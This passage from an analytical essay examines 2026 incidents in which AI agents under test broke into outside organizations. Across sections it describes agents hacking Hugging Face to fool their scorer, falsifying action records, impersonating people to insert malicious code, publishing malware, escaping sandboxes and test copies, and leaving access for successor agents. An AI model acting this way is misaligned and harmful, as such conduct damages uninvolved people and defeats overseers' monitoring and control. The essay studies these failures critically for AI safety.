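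OpenAI played no part in stopping the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended simultaneously early on July 12, for reasons investigators could not determine. Hugging Face cut off access to its systems on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. By July 19, agents had also seized administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert. OpenAI's staff connected the two events on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. They halted the test and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

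### What the agents wanted

The first explanation was that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do.

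Three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They found that many of the agents had been working on tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Unable to pass honestly, these agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer.

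Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. The incident shows that an AI's hacking ability can far exceed its understanding of its own situation.

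The break-even formula helps explain why impossible tasks had this effect. An agent with an impossible task scores zero whether it gives up or cheats and fails, so unless it is reluctant to cheat, any trick is worth trying, however unlikely to work. Some agents used the same reasoning to recruit others. They looked for agents that had little time left or whose results were already spoiled, and pointed out that these agents would lose no score by volunteering for a risky experiment.

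Many agents volunteered, and some crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the group. One agent became the main organizer and issued about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers.

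The agents' behavior bears on whether to count AIs that attempt a takeover together as one agent or many. Carlsmith treats copies of a model as a single agent if they work toward the same outcomes, and Hubinger expects near-copies to coordinate easily. These agents ran on only two models, and many gave up their own scores for a shared aim. That supports Hubinger's expectation, though perhaps less than it seems, because OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped them.

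Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. At least a fifth of those in the dataset were clearly interested in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries, all of them small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, and they made no effort to hide their reasoning. An AI concealing a plot from its developers would have had strong reason to hide its reasoning. However, the AI tools the investigators relied on to search the transcripts missed some known cases of tampering, so they could have missed more skillful faking too. The investigators also didn't study whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

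### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face incident and found three in which its models had broken into real organizations. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes these runs as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to retrieve secret data from another machine on a fictional network. Meta disclosed a similar breach of one company in August. In September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

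In at least some of these cases, the models attacked the wrong target by mistake. The startup Irregular was running Meta's and Google's tests, and its spokesperson linked the Meta breach to a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular describes one evaluation in which its engineers invented a company name that turned out to belong to a real website. The instructions gave the models the name and the addresses of the simulated target. Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a handful tried to get into the real site. That was a serious error, but they may still have been trying to follow their instructions, since the site had the name they were given.

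A case involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model is harder to explain in this way. During a test, a Mythos 5 agent published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry of Python code. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. PyPI then removed the package. The agent was still pursuing its test, but it had used the computers of people who had no part in the test.

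In one case that didn't involve a hacking test, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form claiming that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. The model seems to have been trying only to complete its exercise.

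Many of these incidents came to light late, as the table shows.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 21 (OpenAI's role) | 10 days |
| Claude and the Philadelphia police site | July 18 | October 9 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | September 24 | 14 weeks |
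| Gemini at three companies | May | September 18 | 4 months |
| Suspected agents at Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Late September | 4 months |

Outsiders found some of this activity before the developers mentioned it. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of a public web-security service and traced agent activity back to at least March 6, more than two months before the Hugging Face attack. They found three attempts to hack public data providers and linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI. A week later, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable and colleagues reported two crude, unsuccessful attempts to hack government sites. They found no case in those records of agents obtaining non-public information.

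### Deception in the UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet.

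Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unauthorized actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier agent had left for them.

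In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In another case, a member of the public suspected that a file from the agent was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment.

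On July 28, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data transfers and ended every run within an hour. But the behavior had started on July 25, and the alert came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI concluded that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

AISI believes that the agents acted to complete their task. Some instructions contained errors that led the agent to think there was no permitted solution, which fits the pattern at OpenAI. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. It is unclear when the agent realized that it was dealing with real people. Anthropic addressed that doubt in a later review by telling Mythos 5 that it was on the wrong path and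 that the developers were real, but the company still found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack.

Developers hope that inhibitions of the kind Carlsmith describes, such as a trained aversion to deception, would keep an AI from attempting a takeover even when it had a good chance of succeeding. In these tests, any such aversion was too weak to stop the systems from using deception to finish an exercise. An aversion to seizing control of the world might be much stronger, but nobody has shown that it is.

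### The October tests at Epoch AI

OpenAI and AISI stress that they had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users. Trajectory Labs, a research company, left the built-in safeguards on when it tested in October whether agents would break rules if given an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. The problems supposedly belonged to a benchmark run by Epoch AI, so the agents went to Epoch's website. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not confirmed this.

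On October 20, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's website for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch's staff noticed and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the agents sent 487 messages in three hours, some under the names of real Epoch employees, along with 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it reread the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three events, and the agents obtained no private data in any of them.

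The two organizations then moved the tests to a copy of the site. On October 23, some of the agents recognized the copy and reached the real one. Researchers usually worry that an AI that recognizes a staged test will behave well until the test is over. These agents instead treated the test environment as an obstacle to the task, presumably because the answers they were looking for could not be in a copy. This is easier to notice than pretended good behavior, but it still makes staged tests less reliable.

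Trajectory Labs also ran agents in environments fully isolated from any network. The agents tried to switch off what looked like the control blocking their access, and succeeded in all three completed runs. The control was fake, so they gained nothing. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, since an agent with a 70% chance of doing this in each run would do it in all three about a third of the time.

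### The abilities an attempt would need

To take over, an AI would need abilities similar to those in RAND's study of extinction: controlling physical systems, hiding while persuading people to help, and surviving without humans. The incidents give rough evidence of how well current systems can do these things.

Breaking into computers is the strongest ability of current systems. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in commercial software and got into the production systems of a technology company. They took over computers, but not weapons, factories or power stations. The attacks on government websites were much cruder, and most failed.

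Working together made the agents more capable. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. One was testing how the scorer behaved after an agent had finished and could no longer observe anything. If that holds for other tasks, tests of single agents will underestimate what large groups of them can do. However, the group did not find a general way to cheat the scorer during the period METR studied.

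The agents were worse at hiding and persuading. The method for faking records left visible traces when an agent set it up, and agents found no way to erase what they had already done. The fake identities in AISI's tests did not persuade the maintainer, and the messages to Epoch's staff did not obtain any private data. But these people had reasons to be suspicious, and an AI that contacts thousands of people needs to fool only a few.

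The agents could not survive by themselves because they ran on their developers' computers. When the main organizers' runs ended on July 12, activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But on July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. Leaving tools for a successor is much easier than self-replication, in which an AI would copy its own weights to outside computers and keep running there, but it means that ending a run does not end all of its effects.

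### Whether any case lies inside the window

None of these incidents is known to be a takeover attempt, and all of them belong under lesser unauthorized harm. Where investigators could read the agents' reasoning, they found that the agents were trying to pass a test or finish a task and had gained control as a means to that end.

Some critics think even the word "rogue" is misleading. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," one told Scientific American, adding that such language can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. This criticism fits the breaches in Irregular's tests well. It is less convincing for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents recognized that they were going beyond their task, and it doesn't apply to the false murder tip.

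Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI systems, takes the incidents much more seriously. He points out that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorized, at several developers with multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent it. He concludes that the problem may be hard to fix rather than a quirk of one company's training. Counting companies slightly overstates the evidence, because Irregular was running the tests behind both the Meta and Google cases, and the Meta case shared a fault with Anthropic's. But OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs used separate environments and saw much the same behavior.

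California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes the incidents as losses of control, and his office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. This description is compatible with the task-driven reading, which concerns the agents' motives. People lose control of a system when they cannot keep it within the limits they set, whether or not it is seeking power.

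The agents at OpenAI were also misaligned in the sense used here, since they pursued an aim, fooling the scorer, that their developers had not intended and would reject. Their misalignment was milder than most takeover stories assume, because the aim was narrow and they would have had no further use for power once the test was over. Carlsmith's agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little reason to seize control of anything, and an agent with a few days has only slightly more.

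Less reassuringly, some agents with almost no time left sacrificed their own chances to help agents that would continue after them. So their concern extended beyond their own runs, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions for an AI to seek power. It extended only to other agents' test scores, but no one had asked for it.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on a post republished from the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested that the problem might be simpler than a desire for power. A system that tries very hard to complete its task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence its evaluator. If that is right, such a system could enter this capability range without gaining any new ambition. It might one day attempt a takeover because it judged control to be the best way to complete some longer task.

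The closest thing to a bid for independence is a case OpenAI disclosed in September, in which an agent reportedly removed the "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This alarming phrase doesn't establish what the agent expected to gain, and refusing to be subservient falls far short of attempting a takeover.

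The incidents are also some evidence that the models that caused them were not secretly waiting for a chance to take over. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights within two weeks of the attack, so a model with that plan would have made a serious mistake by risking getting caught over a test score. The good behavior of other models is not similar evidence, because an AI waiting for its chance would also have behaved well.

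These systems are well below the window's upper edge. Hugging Face removed them by cutting off their access, and a single volunteer stopped the attack on the open-source project by refusing. Nobody can say how close they are to the lower edge, because that edge depends on aims these systems have not shown. A model with the same abilities that wanted control and had nothing to lose might already find an attempt worthwhile, even at very poor odds.

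### What people did afterwards

*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the break-in. On May 12, an agent left the first note asking other agents for help. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. The staff on duty traced it to agents passing messages through a shared service, but advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on July 4, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of that service. They fixed the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

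Each of these warnings was small, and responders could explain it as a fault in a test of how well agents could hack. They also did not know how much the agents were communicating. Somebody noticed nearly every step, but nobody put the steps together, which is a less familiar way of missing a warning than shrugging it off, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

The attack itself got a much stronger response. OpenAI removed the test, shut down the model family by July 23, and on July 25 stopped all work that used the model or its derivatives. It invited the outside investigators in before its own inquiry had finished. AISI began building tighter network controls and live monitoring, and decided to plan future tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

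Despite these measures, another OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on September 20. Five days later, the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (Infobae, 2026) reports that California alleges the pause lasted only five days. At the recent pace of progress, capabilities rise by about a fifth of a point on Epoch's index in that time, so a pause that short would barely change how long AI spends in the window, though it may have been long enough to fix a particular flaw.

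OpenAI's decision on September 28 to delay its GPT-6.1 Astra model is better evidence that people heeded the failures. The company said the model was much better at completing tasks, but its researchers were worried about unauthorized behavior. OpenAI delayed the model over this concern, before it had caused any public disaster. The competitive pressure described earlier discourages such decisions, and one delay does not show that a developer would accept a long one.

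Lessons also spread slowly between organizations. OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the Hugging Face attack in late August. Two months later, the agents in Trajectory Labs' tests set up their own message board in much the same way. Trajectory Labs has admitted failings in its procedures, and Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that the organization suspended all its safety tests on November 2.

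One of the METR and Redwood investigators called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. It could be the last if developers respond as Magma does in Cotra's story, by penalizing the misbehavior they can see until only the well-hidden kind is left. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely than Mythos 5 to take destructive actions. That is good news if the models' aims have improved, but we would also expect it if they had only learned which actions get them caught.

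Other people can judge this only if they hear about the failures. OpenAI began reporting incidents under a new disclosure framework in September. In October it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It had taken months to discover or disclose the two it rated "critical" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of at least 80 losses of control. No court has tested the allegations, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had been transparent and that every major AI lab had the same problem (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

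If people outside the company learned of takeover attempts at that rate, about one in three, they would get fewer warnings than in the earlier illustration, where they noticed half of all failures. Given a long enough window, the chance of a noticed failure before the first success would fall only from 90% to 87% if attempts succeed 5% of the time, but from 43% to 34% if they succeed 40% of the time. Secrecy therefore reduces the chance of a warning most when attempts have a good chance of succeeding, which is also when people most need one.

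OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, study its unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo will look for signs of sabotage and hidden misbehavior. Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property. An auditor with this access might catch a pattern like the one OpenAI's staff missed between May and July, if it fell within the agreed period.

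Governments have moved more slowly than the developers. In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, President Trump called warnings about AI "a hoax". His AI task force met in November, eight months after the earliest agent activity that Cable and colleagues could confidently identify. It discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration has not announced any reporting requirements.
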